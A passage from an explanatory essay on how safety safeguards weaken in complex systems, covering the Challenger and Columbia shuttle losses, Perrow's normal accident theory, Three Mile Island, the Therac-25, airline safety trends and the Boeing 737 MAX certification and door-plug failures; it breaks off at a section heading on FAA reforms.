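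Feynman found a similar decline in standards in the shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule was that two sample engines must run without failure for twice as long as an engine would be allowed to operate. Then cracks appeared in the blades of a fuel pump, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A safety factor of two would have set the limit at half that time, but NASA set it at the full 1,375 seconds. To justify this limit, NASA cited a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others with at least as much running time had 17 cracked blades between them.

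NASA then changed its definition of failure. America's aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA began to count only a blade that had broken completely. Under that definition no engine had failed, and cracks became a maintenance problem. Feynman conceded that this could be right if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but nobody had shown that they did. By the time he wrote, a new blade design appeared to have stopped the cracking.

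Feynman saw no lowering of standards in the shuttle's flight software, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money. An independent group tested every change as a suspicious customer would, and any error it found led to a careful study of the cause. It had found only about six. The programmers worked for the same agency and under the same launch schedule as the booster engineers, so pressure alone cannot explain why standards fell for the boosters but not for the software. Clearer test results may have helped, since a program that gives the wrong answer has failed, while a burned ring that still seals can be taken as either a warning or a success.

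### *Columbia*, 2003

Seventeen years later, NASA lost another shuttle, *Columbia*. During launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's wing. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board.

Foam had been hitting the shuttles since the first flight in 1981. This violated the specifications, but NASA had expected some damage to the tiles that protect a shuttle from the heat of re-entry, and it had budgeted for replacing them. NASA therefore treated foam damage as a repair job from the start. Vaughan found no series of worried memos like those before *Challenger*. This makes *Columbia* a less clear example of normalization, since people did not have to gradually relax a limit if they had never treated the damage as dangerous.

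The discussions during *Columbia*'s flight resembled the teleconference more closely. The mission lasted 16 days, and engineers who had seen video of the impact wanted satellite images of the wing. Managers turned down the requests because they had not come through the proper channels. Taking the pictures would also have meant turning the shuttle, which would have lengthened the mission and probably delayed an important later launch. Once again, managers expected engineers to prove that there was a danger, although the pictures might have supplied the proof. According to Vaughan, the managers themselves relied on one influential person's opinion without hard data.

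After *Challenger*, NASA set up a database to track every anomaly, involved engineers throughout the review process and brought astronauts into management. It also created a safety office at headquarters, but did not give it the direct authority over other safety staff that the Commission had recommended. The safety offices at NASA's centres still depended for funding on the projects they checked. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again, while NASA also had a new schedule to meet for the International Space Station. Some of the protection added after 1986 had therefore worn away before *Columbia*'s final flight.

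### Conformity or calculation?

The Presidential Commission put much of the blame for the *Challenger* disaster on managers. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their own engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer", and that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves. The Commission also described an overambitious schedule. NASA planned 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine flights of 1985 were already straining its resources. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the charge that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were dangerous.

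Vaughan began her research expecting to study misconduct, but she told Times Higher Education that the actions she had taken for violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". Waiving a launch constraint, for example, was an established procedure. Her 1996 book argues that managers and engineers together had come to believe that the joint was safe enough. It rejects the view that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the schedule. The Field Guide's summary of the book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls that view a story of "amoral calculation".

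Vaughan and the Commission agree that schedule pressure played a part. Vaughan writes of a "culture of production", created partly by politicians who gave NASA ambitious goals and too little money. NASA would ground the shuttle for a clear threat such as a cracked fuel duct, but it had no time to fully study a problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan and the Commission disagree about whether the pressure made managers take a risk they recognised or shaped what they saw as a risk in the first place.

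The testimony gives Vaughan considerable support. Even Boisjoly said he had been comfortable with flying in normal temperatures, because tests showed that the secondary ring would hold contact during the first moments of ignition. Engineers as well as managers had signed off on the burns, and Lund's failure to notice the reversed burden of proof is easier to explain by habit than by calculation.

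But her claim that people conformed to the rules goes too far. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Presidential Commission found that the constraint for the O-ring problem never reached that level. Mulloy testified that the review records had made everyone aware of the problem, but the Commission found no mention of it in the records for *Challenger*'s flight. Not everyone believed the joint was safe, either. Ray objected to it in the 1970s, and in 1985 Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors.

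Normalization explains the years before the accident better than the night before it. From 1981 to 1985, most people involved seem to have believed their own reasons. On 27 January, the engineers told managers directly that those reasons did not cover such cold weather, but their company depended on NASA as a customer, and its managers gave way. The managers' long-standing belief in the joint made this easier but does not fully excuse them.

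The disagreement affects which remedy is likely to work. Replacing managers should help if a few of them gambled, but if the organisation taught people to see damage as normal, the replacements will learn to see it that way too. The *Columbia* accident favours the second view, since different people made similar choices 17 years after *Challenger*. But it is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she worked for the board that investigated *Columbia* and wrote most of the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents.

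*System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) compares NASA with American air traffic control, which Vaughan observed at four sites between 2000 and 2017. Air traffic control also had tight schedules, too little money and periodic staff shortages, yet she found that controllers kept traffic safe over that period and learned from small failures. This suggests that scarcity need not lead an organisation to accept danger as normal. But the difference between the two jobs may matter as much as anything the organisations did. Controllers guided standardised aircraft, while NASA's shuttle was an experimental machine that produced unexpected faults on every mission, and its engineers had to decide each time which were warnings.

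## Whether complexity itself weakens safeguards

The space shuttle was far more complicated than a cable car, and it is tempting to blame complexity for the loss of its safeguards. That can mean three different things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Complexity causes more accidents | Higher accident rates in complex systems than in simple ones that do equally dangerous work with equal care |
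| Complexity hides the condition of safeguards | Faults in safeguards that last longer, or surprise staff more often, in complex systems |
| Complexity makes safeguards costlier, so managers have more reason to cut them | Higher prices for the same protection in complex systems, and managers who cut it for that reason |

One claim can be true without the others. A plant might have many hidden faults but few accidents, because it has many layers of protection.

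### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The best-known argument that complexity causes accidents is Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry from around 2001, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail.
2. Engineers therefore add safeguards, such as spare equipment and alarms.
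3. In an interactively complex system, two or more small failures occasionally combine in a way nobody foresaw. The combination can defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.
5. No amount of effort can rule out every such combination, so sooner or later there will be an accident.

Perrow called this a system accident, or a "normal" accident, because it is an inescapable part of the system even if it is very rare. He thought most accidents have simpler causes and are preventable. He counted Bhopal and *Challenger* among the preventable ones because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes, so by his own account neither disaster supports the theory.

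Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once. That conclusion depends on how high the risk is, which his theory cannot determine. If nobody can foresee every combination of failures, the risk is above zero, but it could be one accident in a thousand years or one in ten million.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Perrow developed the theory from an accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* traces the accident to several small failures. A faulty valve upset the system that purified water for the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The normal water supply stopped, and the backup supply could not get through because staff had left two valves closed after a routine test. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve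 opened to release it but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed that the relief valve was closed, because it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

Emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. But the operators saw the water rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. They had been trained never to let it fill completely, so they cut the pumps back to about half. No instrument measured the water around the core, and steam made the other readings misleading. More than half the core melted. Perrow thought the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't seen what was wrong.

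He counted four main failures and argued that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, apparently the valve indicator.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, attributes the accident to management failures, especially in passing on information, rather than to complexity itself. Much of the evidence comes from Perrow's own account. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and its core was undamaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The memo stalled in the customer service department, and the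 company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island. The same kind of valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, call the accident an exact replica of events in Ohio and Switzerland, which makes it hard to call unforeseeable.

Perrow had already argued in 1981 that warnings stand out only after an accident. Power companies sent the nuclear regulator about 2,000 event reports a year. The memo stalled partly because experts at Babcock & Wilcox feared that leaving the pumps on would cause a different kind of damage. After the accident, the company issued new instructions that favoured leaving them on. These proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company revised them to be closer to the old ones.

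This is a good defence of the operators and of the engineers who disagreed about the pumps, but it does not explain why the valve indicator didn't show whether the valve was open. The valve had already failed once in the same reactor, and nobody had to settle the argument about the pumps before fitting an instrument that showed its position.

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, adds that the theory covers very few accidents and that its terms are too loosely defined to identify which ones. Three Mile Island illustrates the problem. Perrow wrote that nobody does anything seriously wrong in a pure system accident, but also that people at every level of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

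### Safeguards nobody could see

The accident is better evidence that complexity hides the condition of safeguards. Operating staff could check a dozen valves on every shift, but not the one or two thousand in this plant. They testified that at times they would expect to find one or two in the wrong position for no good reason. One operator knew of two such cases in the previous year and about five in the reactor's short history.

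Checking did not always help. Staff kept a book of the valves that had to stay locked, but it was sometimes out of date. The relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so operators could no longer take a hot drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open. During the accident, so many alarms sounded that operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. As late as 1981, Perrow described the core as damaged but not melted.

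Complexity was only partly responsible. Perrow suggested that the plant's indicators showed the position of a switch instead of the valve because that kind was cheaper. Better instruments would have made the same valves easier to check.

The psychologist James Reason argued in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) that layered defences, though a great engineering achievement, make a system "opaque to those who control it". He used the term "latent failures" for mistakes that lie dormant until something else goes wrong. As evidence, he cited an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these, and most came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and organisations.

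Reason expected complex systems to contain more latent failures, but he also thought that fewer of them could cause an accident in a simple system, because it has fewer defences. So a complex system need not have more accidents, even if it has more latent failures. He admitted that his idea would be of little use if people could find latent failures only after an accident. The 1983–84 figures do not solve this problem, because they describe events that had already happened. They also include no simpler plants for comparison.

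### When a new safeguard adds a new danger

Adding a safeguard makes a system more complex, and occasionally the safeguard itself causes an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

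The American political scientist Scott Sagan developed this into a general argument about redundancy, the use of spare parts or people in case others fail. One of his examples, as Institutional Investor retells it, is an aircraft with extra engines. If a plane can fly on one engine and each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, two engines both fail on one flight in a million, and four all fail on one in a trillion. But if one engine failure in 100 is an explosion that destroys the plane, a plane with two engines crashes about 21 times in a million flights, and a plane with four crashes about 40 times. Adding the two extra engines almost eliminates the risk of losing all power but nearly doubles the total risk of a crash.

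Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought that more guards could make a site less secure in three ways:

- One of the new guards might be working for the attackers. This is a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every layer.
- Each guard may make less effort, expecting the others to act.
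- Managers may feel safer and take more risks.

How much this loss of effort matters depends on numbers that nobody has measured. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines Sagan's model, in which guards make less effort as more are added. A lone guard stops 75% of attacks, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then the best number, together stopping about 84% of attacks, and six guards stop none. Bunn made the 15% cut proportional, so that each added guard leaves everyone with 85% of their previous effectiveness. Five guards then stop about 92% of attacks, and six stop almost as many. With a cut of only 5%, a larger force stops nearly every attack.

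Sagan presented the argument as a warning and did not recommend against hiring guards. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation cannot show how strong these mechanisms are at a real site, though Bunn pointed out that mock attacks could help measure this.

Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow treated redundancy as almost the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, or add slack so that a failure doesn't spread. These changes often make a system simpler.

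### The Therac-25, 1985–1987

Removing a safeguard can also expose faults it had masked. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

Machines before the Therac-25 had hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevented an unsafe treatment even if the computer commanded one. The Therac-25's designers left these out and relied on software, so faults that the interlocks had masked in the older machines could now kill patients.

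A made-up example shows why a good record had been misleading. Suppose the software orders a dangerous dose once in 10,000 treatments, and an interlock stops all but one in 1,000 of those doses. A million treatments would then have a 90% chance of injuring nobody, and the software would look safe. Without the interlock, the same million treatments would injure about 100 people. Anyone who had counted how often the interlock acted, and asked why, would have found the problem.

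Doctors and the manufacturer had early warnings. The Therac-25 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, was among those modified in September 1985 after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. In December, a woman treated on it developed red, parallel stripes on her hip, and her treatment continued. Leveson and Turner write that nobody acknowledged a malfunction in Yakima or in an earlier overdose at Kennestone until people understood the later accidents.

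Leveson and Turner found that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in deciding what the software should do, such as failing to plan for a certain condition, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. A separate interlock can protect against both because it blocks dangerous commands whatever their cause. It must be independent of the software, however, and Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

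The case supports the claim about hidden safeguards, although here a working safeguard hid the faults in another part of the machine. It provides less evidence about cost. No official body investigated the accidents, and Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how the manufacturer developed and managed the software.

### Does complexity make safeguards more expensive?

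Perrow gives one example that fits the claim that complexity itself weakens safeguards. In 1973 America's Atomic Energy Commission decided that existing nuclear plants, and those it would license over the next four years, did not need a second emergency shutdown system, because it considered the cost prohibitive. But the commission was declining to add a safeguard, not weakening an existing one, and adding one to a finished plant can be expensive even if the plant is simple.

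Other evidence suggests the opposite. Reason observed that cheap computing had made many new defences possible, so some safeguards became cheaper as systems grew more complex. Pressure to save money can also be what makes a system more tightly coupled in the first place. The steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's reactors could boil dry in two or three minutes if the water supply stopped, compared with 15 or 30 in some other designs. The design had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine shut down. After the accident, the company gave up this advantage by making the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

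To test the claim, researchers would have to compare what the same level of protection costs in simple and complex systems, then check whether managers cut the more expensive safeguards more often. None of these cases includes such a comparison.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few disasters. They called them high-reliability organisations. Their examples included two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, an electricity grid and firefighting teams. They concluded that such organisations share four habits:

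- Leaders treat both safety and performance as goals, and staff agree on them.
- Staff share a culture of reliability.
- The organisation learns from accidents and near misses.
- It has plenty of backup equipment and people.

The shared culture was an answer to a dilemma Perrow had described. In a tightly coupled system, only people at the top can see the whole situation, and they have to act fast, but in a complex system, only people on the spot can understand a strange combination of small failures. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. Weick argued that it could if everyone shared the same culture, since people with the same priorities can make their own decisions without working against each other.

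If this is right, accidents are not inevitable in complex systems, because good organisations can manage complexity. The air traffic controllers Vaughan watched learning from small failures would be an example.

Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in these studies were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay its flights in bad weather. Safety was also the main purpose of most of these organisations, so they had fewer conflicts between safety and production than a chemical company. Perrow reports that Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in America's nuclear weapons system, and found that the high-reliability theory explained them less well.

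Roberts's definition of high reliability was also too broad. It included any organisation that could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues note that many dangerous activities could go wrong at any second. Because a day has 86,400 seconds, an organisation could have an accident every day and still qualify by avoiding one in the remaining seconds.

The researchers also chose organisations for their good records, which is the reverse of studying only accidents. Companies that had disasters may have had the same four habits.

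But the critics' defence of Perrow weakens the case for his pessimism. Perrow listed air transport among the complex, tightly coupled systems. If controllers made it safe by adding space between aircraft, then designers can reduce tight coupling. And if defenders of the theory call every safe system simple or loosely coupled after seeing its safety record, no safe system can count as evidence against the theory.

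### Half a century of safer flying

Airlines provide the strongest evidence against the claim that complexity causes more accidents. Since the 1960s airliners have gained computers, automated controls and systems that warn of collisions. Over the same period, as MIT News' *Study* reports, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that the risk of dying on a flight roughly halved every decade:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
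|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Flying was therefore about 39 times safer at the end than at the start. Newer figures, which are for accidents per flight rather than deaths per boarding, also show an improvement. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. The year 2025 was worse than average, with eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board, more than three-quarters of them in two crashes.

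In an encyclopedia entry, Perrow admitted that flying had become about as safe as a risky activity can be, but predicted that the growth of air travel would guarantee "catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". Airlines averaged 34.5 million flights a year in 2021–2025, but had about six fatal accidents a year, including small ones.

Complexity may still have added some risk while better training and equipment removed more. Some parts of flying also became simpler in Perrow's sense. He noted that a jet engine is less complex than a piston engine, and that better spacing had loosened the coupling between aircraft. Barnett and Reig Torra measured deaths, not complexity, so their figures cannot separate these effects. The figures do show that an industry can add a great deal of complicated technology and still become much safer.

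### What airlines had that other industries lacked

Barnett credits technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of American regulators and accident investigators. Airlines also operate a huge number of similar flights, an advantage that a nuclear plant or space agency cannot copy. At the recent average rate, the 38.7 million flights of 2025 should have had about seven fatal accidents. If the risk doubled, there would be about 14 in a year. At the old rate, that many would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so people would soon notice the change.

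Managers of nuclear reactors might not notice if the risk of a meltdown doubled, because a clean record would hardly help them tell. In 1981 Perrow expected American reactors to run for about 400 reactor-years over the next five years. If the true risk were one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would be 67%. If the risk were twice as high, the chance would still be 45%.

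The people who run airlines also have strong reasons to care about accidents. Pilots are on board, and a crash kills the airline's own customers. At Bhopal, most of the victims were neighbours who had no say in how the plant operated. Perrow thought companies took more risks when the public would bear the harm from accidents.

Technology alone cannot explain the record, because safety differs greatly between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra divided the world's countries into three groups. In 2018–2022, the risk was about one death per 80 million boardings in the two safer groups, while in the third it was 36.5 times as high as in the safest. Regulation and training probably explain part of the gap, but older aircraft and poorer airports may too. A country's figures can also reflect decisions made elsewhere. The Boeing 737 MAX was designed in the United States, but its two fatal crashes involved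 airlines from Indonesia and Ethiopia, which are both in the third group.

Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for airlines that had not. The audit may have helped, but careful airlines are also more likely to seek and pass it.

### Which claim survives

The best-supported claim is that complexity hides the condition of safeguards. At Three Mile Island, the operators could not see that a valve was open, and interlocks on the Therac-25's predecessors hid faults in those machines. But these are individual cases, and neither provides a comparison of how long faults lasted in simple and complex systems. Simple systems can also hide faults, as the cable fastening of Lisbon's Glória funicular did.

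Complexity does not always cause more accidents, since flying became much safer as aircraft grew more complex. It may still add risk if nothing else changes. Perrow cites a 1999 study of petroleum refineries by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling and supported his theory. The claim about cost has the least evidence.

Hidden faults make it easier for cost pressure to weaken safeguards. A manager who cuts maintenance on a brake that drivers use every day will soon hear complaints, but if the cut is to a backup valve that opens once in ten years, the damage may stay hidden until the valve has to work. Regular tests can reveal the damage sooner, but they cost money too, and a manager can cut them.

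## When a regulator relies on the company: the Boeing 737 MAX

A manager cannot easily cut a test that an outside regulator requires. But regulators must understand a machine to choose the right tests, and the people who understand a complicated machine best usually work for the company that built it. Regulators may therefore let the company do some of the checking itself, an arrangement called delegated oversight. Investors take a similar risk when they trust credit rating agencies paid by bond issuers, as do governments when they rely on AI developers' tests of their own models.

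America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and has delegated more of it as aircraft have become more complex, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under a programme set up in 2005, Boeing had about 1,500 "authorized representatives", employees who checked the company's work on the FAA's behalf. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

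The programme was meant to leave routine work to the companies so that FAA engineers could concentrate on new or safety-critical designs. Its weakness was that the FAA relied partly on the companies' own descriptions to identify those designs.

Delegation is different from regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. A regulator that delegates work can still reject the results, and a captured regulator can approve everything even if it does all the checking itself. An independent regulator may also lack expertise, which makes its engineers likely to miss a danger. Engineers at a captured agency may see the danger, only for their managers to overrule them.

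The FAA showed signs of both problems. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that some of the technical staff were new and had little experience judging whether aircraft were safe. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on the Boeing 787.

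### A new aircraft from an old one

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to use up to 15% less fuel. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees the next month that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He preferred to build a new small aircraft later in the decade. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched the re-engined 737, later called the MAX. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

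Keeping the old design also saved airlines money on training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

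This goal affected the design. In 2013 an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured figure. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several faults to deal with first, after Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive. The older 737 had no such alerting system, and in both cases Boeing was declining to add protection, so neither decision counts as erosion. But the MAX lacked equipment that Boeing had fitted to newer designs.

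### How MCAS outgrew its safeguards

The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines higher and further forward. In some conditions this made the nose tend to rise, which can cause a stall, a dangerous loss of lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated based on readings from a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing.

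In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, which is rare on a passenger flight. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. MCAS could also activate repeatedly. A wrong reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger it, although every MAX had two.

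Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed, so it was still relying on a safety judgement made about a much weaker version. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He later told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

A hypothetical example shows how much a second sensor reduces the risk. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000, and the fleet makes 1.5 million flights a year. If MCAS relies on one sensor, it will misfire about 15 times a year. Even if pilots recover nine times out of ten, there will be about three crashes every two years. If MCAS acts only when two independent sensors are both wrong, it will misfire about once in 6,700 years.

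Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Some Boeing employees noticed the dangers years before the crashes, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in the company's emails and records:

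| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no sign that Boeing shared this; FAA guidance assumed a reaction within four seconds |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim | An authorized representative approved the plan, apparently without telling the FAA |
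| December 2015 | An authorized representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | The FAA later certified the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger MCAS | About three hours later, Boeing asked to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual; an FAA official who did not know of the change agreed |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, engineers asked about faulty readings and repeated activation; colleagues dismissed the concerns | The authorized representative who had raised concerns did not pass them on |

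The minutes of the 2013 meeting gave the reason for the plan. Presenting MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the MAX's certification to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, about a third, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA at first kept approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

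Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says it told the FAA about the software many times, sometimes calling it new, and that FAA staff saw the stronger version in flight tests. The committee's investigators accepted that the FAA knew MCAS existed. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented it as a change to speed trim that would rarely activate, so the FAA did not review it closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the stronger version, and that separate groups within the FAA each had only partial information.

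The aircraft's complexity made the problem harder to see. MCAS was mentioned briefly in a document listing 201 significant changes from the previous 737. The certification file contained 88 "issue papers" on particular features, but none specifically about MCAS. The review panel thought that a paper on MCAS would probably have exposed the danger.

The committee blamed the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture. The disputes over rudder cables and lightning protection support that charge, since the FAA's specialists identified a problem but lost the argument. The MCAS case supports it less, because the official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual did not know how powerful the system had become. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the inspector general and the review panel also found serious gaps in what the FAA knew.

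### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention that the crew had used the cut-out switches.

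The next day, the same aircraft took off as Flight 610 with another crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The MAX was supposed to have an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. On more than 80% of the fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft, it did not work, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and, with an authorized representative's agreement, planned to fix it in 2020. Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the crash, and the manual it gave Lion Air described the alert as if it worked.

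On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people in total. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

### Cost, error, regulation or training?

The evidence for cost pressure is unusually direct. Boeing employees wrote that they wanted to avoid extra certification and training, and the company's contract with Southwest set a financial penalty if the extra training was required. Cost is a weaker explanation for the reliance on a single sensor, since the aircraft already had a second one.

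Ordinary engineering error explains that part better. In June 2016 one Boeing employee wrongly assured another that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) quotes the company as saying it had "learned many hard lessons" from the accidents and its own mistakes. Engineers make mistakes on every large project, and certification is supposed to catch them, but here the wish to avoid attention made that less likely.

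Weak regulation also mattered, and part of the problem was the rules themselves. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no violations, so stricter enforcement of the same rules might have changed little.

The main evidence for blaming the pilots or airlines is the Lion Air flight that landed safely, which shows that a crew could survive the fault. Lion Air also had a poor safety record, and the EU banned it from 2007 to 2016. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and Boeing's own test pilot had reacted too slowly in a simulator. The pilots also had less chance to prepare because Boeing had kept MCAS out of the manual and worked to avoid simulator training. Boeing changed its position in January 2020 and recommended that training.

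### The door plug, 2024

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. CBS News reports that eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

Four bolts should have held the plug in place, and any one of them could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025). Someone at Boeing's factory had put the plug back without any of them, and investigators never found out who. Using four bolts instead of one gives little extra protection if a worker can forget them all at once.

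The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains how the next safeguard failed. Only certain technicians were supposed to open or close door plugs, but none of them was at work when somebody closed the one that later blew out. Nobody filled in the paperwork, so no inspection followed.

The NTSB's final report blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight (quoted in AirlineRatings, *Boeing Blasted in Scathing Report Over Alaska Airlines Door Blowout*, 2025). It also criticised the FAA, whose inspections and audits had failed to resolve Boeing's repeated record-keeping problems (Flying, *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of Door Plug Accident*).

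Delegation explains less here than it does for MCAS. In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAXs, so the FAA itself had cleared this aircraft to fly. Taking back the final check did not help the FAA catch a mistake that workers had made earlier and left out of the records.

### What the FAA changed

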